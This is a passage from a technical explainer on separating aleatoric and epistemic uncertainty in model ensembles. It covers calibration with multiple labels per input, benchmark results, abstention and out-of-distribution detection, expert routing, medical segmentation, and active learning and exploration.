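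Few applications can collect a hundred labels per input, but estimating the split doesn't require the whole mixture. With $k$ labels per input, we can recover the first $k$ moments of the true probabilities (the averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^k$), because the average of $p^j$ is the chance that $j$ labels for the same input are all "cast". Brier entropy contains only $p$ and $p^2$, so two labels per input are enough to estimate its split.

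Estimating average Shannon entropy takes more than two labels per scan. Suppose half of the scans in one group have a true probability of 0.3 and half have 0.7. In a second group, 84% have a probability of 0.5, 8% have 0 and 8% have 1. Two labels for the same scan differ 42% of the time in both groups, but the average entropy is 0.88 bits in the first and 0.84 bits in the second. The groups can't be told apart with three labels per scan either, because their probabilities also have the same third moment, so it takes four. Ahdritz and colleagues recommend Brier entropy for most practical work, since with two outcomes and both entropies scaled to a maximum of 1, it never differs from Shannon entropy by more than 0.15.

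The general guarantee for the number of scans is very conservative. It requires about 74,000 pairs from each level set to estimate the Brier aleatoric uncertainty to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, because it depends on first estimating the whole distribution of snapshots accurately. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that about 740 pairs are enough for the same accuracy and confidence if we count disagreements directly.

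Moments also give a range for the true probabilities. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, given its variance. With a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.01, at least 90% of the scans in the group have a true probability within $\sqrt{0.01/0.1}$, or 0.32, of the mean, which is between 0.28 and 0.92. The ensemble's variance of 0.05 would have given a distance of 0.71, which covers every possible probability. The range describes the doctors' collective opinion on each scan and doesn't predict any one doctor's recommendation.

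### Repairing the estimates with snapshots

If the mixture fails the test, the builder can replace it with one made from real labels. Ahdritz and colleagues do this without retraining the network:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with one label per input.
2. Group the inputs by its predictions, for example all the scans with a predicted probability between 0.60 and 0.65.
3. Collect $k$ independent labels for a separate set of calibration inputs in each group.
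4. Turn each set of $k$ labels into proportions.
5. Use the collection of these proportions, with equal weights, as the predicted mixture for every new input in the group.

With short snapshots, the entropies of the proportions are too low. In the worked case, the repaired two-label mixture puts 17% of its weight on 0, 46% on one half and 37% on 1. Its average Brier entropy is 0.46, half of the true 0.92, because every pair of matching labels gets an entropy of zero. Multiplying by $k/(k-1)$ corrects the Brier entropy, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct the spread of a small ensemble in the same way. The moment estimates already include this correction, but an average of the entropies of the proportions does not.

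The repair also gives every scan in a group the same mixture, so it discards any differences between the ensemble's predictions for those scans. Narrower groups preserve more of these differences but need more labels in total. A builder could keep some of this information by grouping scans by both the ensemble's average prediction and how much its models disagree, then checking whether pairs of doctors disagree at different rates in the resulting groups.

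### The experiment on CIFAR-10H

Ahdritz and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10H, which has at least 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They treated the proportions of an image's labels as its true distribution. They trained their networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then used half of CIFAR-10H for calibration and the other half for testing. For each test image, the aleatoric error is the absolute difference between the method's aleatoric estimate and the average true entropy of the images in its bin.

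| Method | Aleatoric error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.501 | 91.2% |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.308 | 93.2% |
| Epinet, 50 samples | 0.307 | 90.0% |
| Calibrated with 2 labels per image | 0.307 | 91.2% |
| Calibrated with 5 labels per image | 0.158 | 91.2% |
| Calibrated with 10 labels per image | 0.088 | 91.2% |
| Calibrated with 50 labels per image | 0.026 | 91.2% |

The ensemble was the most accurate method, but its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were no better than those of a single network calibrated with pairs of labels. Using ten or more labels reduced the error in these estimates far below the ensemble's. This is good evidence that an accurate ensemble can still be poor at separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

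The comparison favours the calibrated models in two ways. First, they used extra labels that the ensemble never received, about 250,000 of them in the 50-label case. Second, the formula compares each image's estimate with the average for its bin, and the bins were coarse. There were only 100, defined by the most probable class and by which tenth of the scale its probability fell in. A method therefore scores worse for correctly telling images within a bin apart. Suppose a bin contains one image with a true entropy of 0 and one with a true entropy of 1. A method that gets both right has an average error of 0.5, whereas one that gives both images 0.5 has an error of 0.

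The experiment used Shannon entropy without the correction for short snapshots, so much of the error at small $k$ probably comes from labels that match by chance. Pairs might well have done much better with Brier entropy and corrected estimates, so the improvement from two labels to 50 doesn't mean that pairs contain little information.

The size of the errors is hard to interpret. The paper gives the mean true aleatoric uncertainty as 0.17. If the errors are averages over images in the same units, a method that reported zero for every image would have an error of 0.17 and beat the ensemble. It would also beat the model calibrated with pairs, which shouldn't be possible because the entropies of short snapshots average somewhere between zero and the true entropy, so apart from sampling noise their error can't exceed the true mean. Converting that mean from natural logarithms to bits would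 raise it only to 0.25. The errors may instead give every bin equal weight, or the 0.17 may be a mistake, since the reported standard deviation of 1.2 is impossible for entropies over ten classes with that mean. It is therefore safer to use the errors to compare the methods than to judge how large any one error is.

In another experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues compared the repair with training a network to predict snapshots directly, as Johnson and colleagues do for pairs. They used FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, each with ten labels for the person's emotion. With two labels per image, the aleatoric error was 0.349 after the repair and 0.418 with direct training. With four, it was 0.139 and 0.355. Direct training made the classifier slightly more accurate (about 82% instead of 80%), but it needs an output layer that grows rapidly with $k$. The two methods also grouped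 the images differently, so the comparison isn't exact.

The theory gives little assurance at this scale. With ten classes, there are 55 possible two-label snapshots and 92,378 possible ten-label snapshots. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the general theorem therefore requires about 8,200 calibration images per bin with two labels each, or 12.8 million with ten labels each. The experiment had only 5,000 calibration images for all 100 bins. Its results were measured on held-out images, and anyone with a similar number of calibration images would have to rely on the same kind of check.

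### Tests that need only one label

Researchers have proposed tests of the members' predictions that work with only one label per input, which is all that many datasets have. Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, test whether some weighted average of the members' predictions is calibrated, using the same weights for every input. They found that ensembles of deep networks often fail even this test. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, let the weights depend on the input, because different members may be better calibrated in different regions of the input space.

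Failing such a test suggests that the truth lies outside the range of the members' predictions. But an ensemble can pass even if its members have learned nothing about the scans. Suppose one member always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. If 30% of all patients need a cast, giving the second member a weight of 0.3 produces a constant prediction of 30%, which is calibrated. Like any test that uses one label per scan, this one can't distinguish ambiguous scans from an even mix of clear ones.

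Hoarau proposes a condition called epistemic calibration that appears to test the spread itself. Among all inputs that receive a given mixture, let $r$ be the frequency of the outcome. The condition is that the members' average squared distance from $r$ equals the epistemic variance that the ensemble reports. Expanding the square around the averaged prediction gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (r-p_m)^2 = (r-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

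The last term is the reported variance. Setting the left side equal to it leaves $(r-\bar p)^2 = 0$, so the condition holds exactly when $r = \bar p$. The condition constrains only the mean within each reported mixture, not the real spread. The proof in Hoarau's appendix uses the same expansion.

In the worked case, the members predict 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their average squared distance from the observed frequency of 0.6 is 0.05, which equals their variance, so they pass the test even though the true probabilities have a variance of only 0.01. Halving every member's distance from the average, on every input, would reduce the epistemic variance to a quarter. The averages and the groups would stay the same, so the new ensemble would also pass. The test therefore can't show which of the two ensembles gives the right amount of epistemic uncertainty.

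The condition is still stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction is a 60% chance of needing a cast for two equally large groups of scans. Its members agree closely in one group, where 70% of patients need a cast, and disagree in the other, where 50% do. The 60% prediction is calibrated overall but wrong in both groups, and Hoarau's test would detect this with one label per patient. A builder could then recalibrate the averaged prediction separately for high and low disagreement.

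Hoarau estimates the error by grouping inputs that get similar sets of predictions from the ensemble's members. The number of bins in a regular grid grows exponentially with the number of members, so the experiments use clustering instead. In a simulation with 10,000 test points, about 200 clusters gave the best estimate. On CIFAR-10, split into ten yes-or-no tasks, MC dropout and DropConnect (which drops individual weights instead of whole units) did well, and random forests did worst among the ensembles. But most of the methods were only 90% to 93% accurate, and always answering "no" would be 90% accurate. An ensemble whose members all gave every image a 10% chance of "yes" would get a perfect score on this test.

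## Deciding when to trust, defer or flag an input

Once an ensemble's uncertainty estimates have passed tests like these, a hospital can use them to decide which predictions to accept, which scans to send to a specialist and which to set aside. The right score depends on the decision. Total uncertainty is the one to use when deciding whether to accept a prediction, because the chance of an error depends on it. A specialist can reduce only the epistemic part, since nobody can predict a random outcome better than its true probabilities allow. The usual argument is that the members' disagreement is the better score for spotting scans unlike the training data, but the entropy of the averaged prediction often works about as well.

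### Abstaining on likely errors

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its uncertainty is low enough. The builder needs labelled data that the members haven't trained on.

1. Compute the averaged prediction and its entropy for each held-out scan.
2. Sort the scans from least to most uncertain.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the coverage (the fraction of scans the model answers) and the accuracy on those scans.
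4. Choose the threshold that gives the required accuracy, and confirm it on a second held-out set, because the first set's figure will be slightly optimistic.

Suppose the model is right about 880 of 1,000 scans, and a threshold accepts 90% of the correct predictions and 30% of the wrong ones. The hospital then accepts 792 correct predictions and 36 wrong ones. Coverage is 82.8%, and accuracy rises from 88% on all scans to 95.7% on the accepted ones.

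If the hospital knows its costs, it can set the threshold from them. When a wrong answer costs $1,000 and abstaining costs $400, the model should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 40%. This works only if the averaged prediction is calibrated.

With more than two outcomes, ranking inputs by entropy doesn't always put the most likely errors first. Averaged probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a higher entropy than 0.5, 0.5 and 0 (1.37 bits against 1 bit) but a lower chance of error (40% against 50%). One minus the largest probability gives the chance of error directly. In practice, the choice of measure seems to matter little. In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark, a deep ensemble's error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 6.55% with entropy, 6.76% with one minus the largest probability and 6.49% with the Brier version.

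Two summary measures are common, and they can rank methods differently. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 0.5 for a useless uncertainty score and 1 for a perfect one. The area under the accuracy–coverage curve is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage, so it also rises when the model makes fewer errors. For a model with 78.5% accuracy, a random ordering of the predictions gives an area of 0.785 and a perfect ordering gives about 0.975.

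*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, using an ordinary network with about that accuracy as the baseline. All but one of the methods had an area above 0.91, and only a few beat the baseline. Two methods that train a single network to output a distribution over predictions had clearly better AUROCs, but they were less accurate and had no advantage in area. A hospital might therefore prefer a different model depending on whether it wants to find errors or make fewer of them.

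### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data. The builder can set the detection threshold using familiar inputs alone. If the models disagree by more than a certain amount on 5% of familiar held-out scans, a threshold at that level will falsely flag about 5% of familiar scans. To measure how many unfamiliar scans the threshold catches, the builder needs examples of them. Those examples also allow the builder to calculate the AUROC, which is the chance that the models disagree more on an unfamiliar scan than on a familiar one.

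A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms when unfamiliar scans are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, and at the chosen threshold the detector flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest. The radiologist receives 60 unfamiliar scans and 495 ordinary ones, so only about 11% of the flagged scans are unfamiliar.

Disagreement between members can avoid a false alarm that entropy would give, because a familiar but ambiguous scan raises entropy without raising disagreement. But if the members all become unsure about a strange scan, only entropy catches it. Neither score catches a strange scan if all the members are confident of the same answer.

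The original deep ensemble experiments on unseen classes used the entropy of the averaged prediction. Hofman and colleagues follow the newer convention of using total uncertainty to decide when to abstain and epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. In the table, "near" images belong to classes that resemble the training classes, and "far" images are more obviously different. Higher values are better throughout the table.

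| Method | ImageNet, accuracy–coverage area | ImageNet, near AUROC | ImageNet, far AUROC | CIFAR-10, accuracy–coverage area | CIFAR-10, near AUROC | CIFAR-10, far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| MC dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.993 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

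The deep ensemble was the best of these four in every column, but it beat a single network only slightly except on far ImageNet images and near CIFAR-10 images. A single network with temperature scaling reached AUROCs of 0.788 and 0.803 on the near and far ImageNet images, even though it can't measure disagreement between models. On CIFAR-10, ensemble methods that treat the members' predictions as a credal set did better than the usual mutual information, with AUROCs of about 0.918 and 0.951.

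Checking only whether the members choose different classes is a poor substitute for comparing their probabilities. Hofman and colleagues tested an epistemic uncertainty score that is zero whenever all the members predict the same class, as they do for most inputs. When this score replaced mutual information, the deep ensemble's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 fell from 90.1% to 79.9%, and BatchEnsemble's AUROC on one set of unfamiliar ImageNet images fell from 81.8% to 55.0%.

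Mucsányi and colleagues found less support for using disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs, which in their tests were mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs. They tried up to fourteen ways of reducing each method's predictions to one number, and the one that worked best often did not measure disagreement. A shallow ensemble was the best of the methods that produce distributions over predictions, but switching to the standard epistemic estimate lowered its performance to that of an ordinary network. Both benchmarks started their ImageNet networks from pretrained weights, which probably made ensemble members more alike than if they had been trained from scratch.

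Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, rather than using the predictions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) applies this approach to laser scans of a vehicle's surroundings. Its method achieved an AUROC of 91.1%, compared with 73.0% for a baseline labelled DE, apparently a deep ensemble scored by predictive entropy. At the threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar pixels, the method still falsely flagged 40% of familiar ones.

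Feature-based detectors can also depend heavily on which inputs their builders expect. The best detector in Mucsányi and colleagues' test, the Mahalanobis method, was trained on the same corruptions, at the same severity, as those in the test. Its advantage disappeared when the test corruptions were one level more severe.

### Passing a case to an expert

Suppose the ensemble's averaged prediction is 50% for each of two scans. A wrong decision costs $1,000. For $100, a panel of specialists can determine the true probability that the patient needs a cast, but it can't predict the outcome any better than that. The hospital can also abstain and order a new X-ray, for a total of $400. We assume for now that the members' predictions correctly describe the possible true probabilities.

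| | Ambiguous scan | Scan the model can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected cost of using the model | $500 | $500 |
| Panel's remaining errors | $450 | $100 |
| Expected cost of using the panel | $550 | $200 |
| Cost of a new X-ray | $400 | $400 |
| Best choice | New X-ray | Panel |

For the ambiguous scan, the panel would be wrong 45% of the time on average, so its advice is worth only $50 but costs $100. For the other scan, the panel would reduce the chance of error from 50% to 10%. A rule based on total uncertainty would treat both scans the same way.

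Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, develop this idea into a general method. A cheap "weak" model handles most inputs, and an expensive oracle, such as a larger model or a human expert, handles the rest. Let $f(x)$ be the weak model's prediction and $f^*(x)$ the true distribution of outcomes, which the oracle knows. If $L(p^*,p)$ is the expected loss from predicting $p$ when the truth is $p^*$, the costs are

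$$\text{predict: } L(f^*(x),f(x)), \qquad \text{route: } L(f^*(x),f^*(x))+\alpha, \qquad \text{abstain: } \beta.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the penalty for routing an input to the oracle and $\beta$ is the penalty for abstaining. The irreducible loss is the oracle's loss, and the reducible loss is the weak model's additional loss. Routing beats predicting when the reducible loss exceeds $\alpha$, and it also beats abstaining if the irreducible loss is below $\beta-\alpha$. When the reducible loss is less than $\alpha$, it is better to predict if the total loss is below $\beta$ and to abstain if it is above.

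These losses match the uncertainty estimates when the weak model uses the averaged prediction and the predicted mixture is right. The expected reducible loss is then the mutual information for log loss and the variance for the Brier score. If the mixture is wrong, the router can waste money by consulting the panel. Suppose the second scan's true probability is 0.5 and the ensemble members disagree only because of their random seeds. The panel's total cost is then $600.

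Peale and colleagues therefore use Ahdritz and colleagues' repair, which builds the mixture from several labels per input, instead of an ensemble's raw disagreement. They group inputs by the class that a single classifier predicts, then divide each class into ten groups by confidence. They also store the classifier's predictions, so they can decide whether to predict, route or abstain on a new input by comparing the average losses over the stored examples in its group. Since the losses are used only in this last step, a hospital could change them without collecting more labels or retraining anything.

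They prove that if the higher-order calibration error is at most $\epsilon$ and losses never exceed $B$, the router's average cost is at most $B\epsilon$ above that of the best router that sees only the weak model's predictions. The guarantee covers every proper loss and all values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but it can be weak in practice. With losses of up to $1,000 and a calibration error of 0.2, the bound allows an extra $200 per scan, twice the panel's fee.

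Unlike an oracle, a real expert is usually fallible. One doctor's opinion is a single draw from $f^*(x)$, so following it gives an expected error rate of $2p(1-p)$ when the true probability is $p$. In the example, that is 49% for the ambiguous scan and 18% for the other scan. Peale and colleagues extend their theorem to this case and to panels of several doctors, provided the expert's expected loss depends only on the true probabilities and the loss function. The extension doesn't cover a doctor who is unusually bad at reading one kind of scan.

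### What the routing experiments found

Peale and colleagues compared their router with two practical alternatives. One sends the inputs with the highest total uncertainty to the oracle. The other uses a separate model trained to predict the reducible loss from the input and the weak model's prediction. They also calculated the best possible results for a router that knows each input's reducible loss, and for one that must treat all inputs in a group alike.

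On simulated data, their method clearly beat routing by total uncertainty, even when the weak model was calibrated. Conditions were favorable, with 5,000 calibration inputs and 100 labels for each. Many inputs also had a high irreducible loss, and routing by total uncertainty sends these to the oracle for no benefit.

The real datasets were CIFAR-10H and two sets of sentence pairs, SNLI and ChaosNLI, in which the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI has five labels per pair and ChaosNLI has 100. The weak models for CIFAR-10H and SNLI were 87% and 85% accurate, respectively. Peale and colleagues' router did much better than routing by total uncertainty when a weak model was badly calibrated, as many were. After they calibrated the weak models, most of the methods performed almost equally well and close to the best possible result for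 those groups. The gains on real data therefore came mostly from better calibration, and separating the two kinds of uncertainty added little.

SNLI is a limited test of the separation because short snapshots make pairs look less ambiguous than they are. If 80% of people would choose the same label for a pair, its five labels will all agree about a third of the time. Peale and colleagues recommend correcting for this bias, but for simplicity their experiments use the raw proportions.

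Peale and colleagues' router had a clearer advantage when the costs or the available choices changed. A model trained to predict the reducible log loss was very good at routing for log loss, and on some datasets better than their router. It did worse under other losses, such as one that penalises one kind of error more heavily, while their router adapted without retraining. On SNLI, the total cost was also lower when the router could predict, route or abstain than when it had only two of these options.

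A different choice of groups might have shown a larger benefit. In another simulation, the best router using ten groups based on the input did better than the best one using 30 groups based on the weak model's predictions. Peale and colleagues suggest adding features that may indicate ambiguity, such as how blurry an image is. Disagreement within an ensemble could be another useful feature, but they didn't test it.

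### When the two scores rise and fall together

Peale and colleagues connect their results on real data to entanglement, where the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rise and fall together and so provide little separate information. In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues measured entanglement in twelve methods that produce distributions over predictions. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, including deep ensembles and MC dropout. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

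Some of this correlation comes from converting the members' raw scores into probabilities. Suppose two members' log-odds for a cast always differ by 2.

| Midpoint of the log-odds | Members' probabilities | Aleatoric estimate (nats) | Epistemic estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.582 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.993 and 0.953 | 0.116 | 0.009 |

The members' raw scores are equally far apart in the two rows, but both estimates are much larger when the prediction is near 50%. A builder could mistake this for evidence that the model has learned least about ambiguous inputs.

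The data can also cause a real correlation. Ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so a network has fewer chances to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the entropy of human labels, and found it was at most 0.45. They used a different decomposition, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.78, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the formulas also add correlation.

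A low correlation between two scores doesn't guarantee that they are useful. Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score, but none of the methods tracked human disagreement closely. Most had correlations with it of about 0.37 to 0.46. A high correlation doesn't prove that the second score is useless either, since it might still separate inputs with the same total uncertainty. A builder should test whether adding the second score improves the decision.

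Poor image quality creates a similar problem in medicine. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) studies ensembles of different programs that outline the hippocampus in brain scans. A poor image is noisier, which raises aleatoric uncertainty, but it may also be unlike the training images and make the programs disagree. The paper concludes that entropy, variance and mutual information can't easily be attributed to just one of these causes.

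### Medical segmentation with ensembles

Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, tested whether some methods show less entanglement than others. In segmentation, a network classifies every pixel, for example as tumour or healthy tissue. They combined four ways of modelling ambiguity in the image with five options for epistemic uncertainty, one of which was not to model it, and 19 of the 20 combinations were valid. The data were CT scans of lung nodules, MRI scans of tumours behind the nose, and photographs of the retina, with four or five expert outlines for each image.

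They used epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images, aleatoric uncertainty to predict where experts would disagree, and total uncertainty for calibration. For each task, they compared the score that theory recommends, $U_c$, with an alternative, $U_i$, using

$$\Delta = s\,\frac{\arctan(U_c/U_i)-\pi/4}{\pi/4},$$

where $s$ is 1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are better. If epistemic uncertainty detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.8 and aleatoric uncertainty manages 0.6, $\Delta$ is about 0.18. Equal performance gives zero, and a negative value means that the alternative did better.

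The table gives results for ordinary segmentation networks with three sources of epistemic uncertainty. SWAG samples members from a Gaussian fitted to the weights late in training. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 19 and are averaged over the three tasks.

| Method | Performance, lung | Performance, tumour | Performance, retina | $\Delta$, lung | $\Delta$, tumour | $\Delta$, retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
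| Ensemble of five | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| MC dropout | 10.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| SWAG | 9.3 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

The ensemble ranked best of the three in every column, and ensembles were particularly good at detecting unfamiliar images. On the lung scans, an ensemble of diffusion models, which generate many possible outlines, performed slightly better overall, with an average rank of 3.7. Christensen and colleagues recommend the ordinary ensemble unless the user needs a generative model, and suggest dropout as an alternative that needs less computation.

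The retina photographs are the most realistic test of unfamiliar inputs. Christensen and colleagues trained on 648 photographs from one brand of camera and tested on 264 more from that brand and 271 from two other brands. For the lung and tumour scans, they instead made images unfamiliar by adding artificial blur, noise and similar changes, which may be easier or harder to detect than a real change of equipment.

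These results are good evidence that ensembles' scores suit their intended tasks better than scores from methods that need less compute, but weaker evidence that ensembles separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues point out that $\Delta$ doesn't measure the statistical dependence between the scores, and a more accurate epistemic score can improve $\Delta$ without making the scores less correlated. The strong correlation on ImageNet is therefore compatible with the favourable values of $\Delta$ in medical images.

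For every method that modelled epistemic uncertainty, the epistemic estimates also averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric estimates, so total uncertainty was almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it didn't help. Small epistemic estimates can still detect unfamiliar images well, because the AUROC depends only on their order.

Segmentation also requires combining thousands of pixel scores into one score per image. Uncertainty tends to concentrate along borders, so averaging over the whole image can make every large nodule look unfamiliar. Christensen and colleagues instead divided the total by the length of the predicted border, which worked best on the lung scans but made less difference on the other datasets.

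### When a threshold stops working

A threshold can fail on new data even if the score still ranks inputs well. Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs until accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant for nearly all the methods. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. ImageNet's larger training set may explain the difference, so it would be risky to assume that a hospital's much smaller dataset will behave the same way.

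The accepted predictions can become less accurate even if the AUROC stays constant. For example, a new scanner could reduce the model's accuracy from 88% to 60% while the earlier threshold still accepts 90% of correct predictions and 30% of wrong ones.

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted, of 1,000 scans | 792 | 540 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 36 | 120 |
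| Coverage | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy of accepted predictions | 95.7% | 81.8% |

The AUROC is unchanged if the scores of correct and wrong predictions keep the same distributions, but the error rate among accepted predictions has more than quadrupled. A hospital could instead send a fixed number of the most uncertain scans to a radiologist each day. That would keep the workload steady but wouldn't guarantee accuracy on the rest.

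The fall in coverage is a useful warning because the hospital can see it without any labels. But coverage may not fall if the model becomes confidently wrong on the new scans, so the hospital can't rely on coverage alone. Checking the labels of 200 accepted scans from the new scanner would estimate their accuracy with a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, precise enough to detect a fall from 96% to 82%.

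## Choosing what data to collect and which actions to avoid

A hospital that pays doctors to label scans from a new scanner has to choose which scans to send them. Disagreement between an ensemble's members can guide this choice, as well as the actions of an agent that learns by trial and error or the training of a language model against a learned score. These uses are riskier than flagging a scan because a bad estimate changes the data the model learns from or the outputs it produces, which can cause further errors.

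### Labelling where the members disagree

In active learning, a model starts with few labels and selects the inputs that people should label next. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derive a selection rule from how much a label should teach the model. If $\theta$ stands for the model's unknown parameters and $D$ for the data so far, the best input to label is the one with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about $\theta$:

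$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[\theta \mid x, y, D].$$

Computing this directly would mean updating the model for every candidate input and every label it might receive, then measuring the entropy of a distribution over all the weights. But the expression is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is the same in both directions, so it also equals

$$H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[y \mid x, \theta].$$

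This version can be computed from predictions alone. For an ensemble, it equals the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric estimate. Houlsby and colleagues call the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

The two versions agree for the four members at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose one of these members is right and each is equally likely to be, so the uncertainty about which one is 2 bits. The label "cast" has a probability of 0.6 and would change the members' weights to 37.5%, 29.2%, 20.8% and 12.5%, leaving 1.896 bits. "No cast" would leave 1.749 bits. On average 1.837 bits remain, so the label is expected to provide 0.163 bits of information, or 0.113 nats, which is the value the entropy split gave for these members.

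A small pool of unlabelled scans shows why total uncertainty is a poor guide.

| Scan | Members' probabilities of a cast | Total (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.95, 0.8, 0.4, 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| E | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 |

If the hospital can label only two scans, total uncertainty selects A and B, from which the model would learn almost nothing, while BALD selects C and D. Labelling ambiguous scans doesn't make them less ambiguous, so the first rule would keep choosing scans like A. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations of this failure, in which the rule repeatedly queried noisy regions or points close to the boundary between classes. The rule was designed for regression problems with the same noise everywhere, where the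 second term is constant and leaving it out does no harm.

BALD scores each scan separately, so it can select redundant scans when the hospital labels in batches. If the pool contains a near copy of scan C, both score 0.40 bits, but once the hospital has labeled one, a label for the other provides only 0.21 bits on average. To avoid this, the hospital can retrain after every label, which is slow with an ensemble, or choose a varied batch.

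Some of the evidence that ensembles do this better than MC dropout comes from image classification. *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (2018) found that mode collapse, in which an approximation covers only part of the posterior, made active learning with MC dropout worse, and that using an ensemble improved performance. *Large-Scale Visual Active Learning with Deep Probabilistic Ensembles* (2018) states that the best active learning methods of the time were based on ensemble uncertainty, and that MC dropout needs a very well-tuned dropout rate.

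MC dropout remains in use because active learning retrains the model in every round, and retraining a whole ensemble takes more compute. *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning* (2023) retrains each member of a deep ensemble on a new random 70% of the labelled data in each round, and offers MC dropout as a faster substitute. *Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning and its Application to Ecology* (2025) uses MC dropout for its image classifier.

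The results are less encouraging for language models. Houlsby and colleagues extended BALD to preference labels, which record which of two items a person prefers. Reward models learn from such labels to score a language model's answers. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which ensemble-based active learning for reward models did no better than labelling randomly chosen examples. The estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model.

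If the spread is too small on some inputs, BALD never selects them for labelling. For example, if all the members are confidently wrong about a rare fracture, its scans score zero, and the hospital doesn't collect the labels that would expose the error. Choosing some of the scans at random is an easy protection against this. A spread that is too large by the same factor everywhere does little harm, because the selection depends mostly on the order of the scores, but one that is too large only on noisy scans wastes as many labels as selecting by total uncertainty would.

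### Exploring with one member at a time

A reinforcement learning agent chooses its own data by acting. It usually estimates the value of each action, meaning the total future reward it can expect afterwards. A common way to explore is to take the action with the highest estimated value but occasionally a random one. This works badly when a reward is many steps away. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) uses a test problem in which an agent starts near one end of a chain of $N$ states and finds the large reward only at the other end. The paper gives a lower bound of $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes for learning the task by unplanned exploration, which is about 524,000 episodes for 30 states.

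Bootstrapped DQN extends DQN, a deep network that estimates action values. Its network has one shared body and several output heads, each of which estimates the values separately. At the start of every episode, the agent picks a head at random. Until the episode ends, it always takes the action to which that head assigns the highest value.

Keeping the same head is essential. Suppose half the heads favour going right along the chain and half favour going left. An agent that keeps one head has a 1/2 probability of going right ten times in a row, while an agent that picks a new head at every step has a probability of 1/1,024. In the experiments, only the agent that kept the same head performed well on long chains. Agents that redrew the head at every step or combined the heads into one policy did not, although they used the same architecture.

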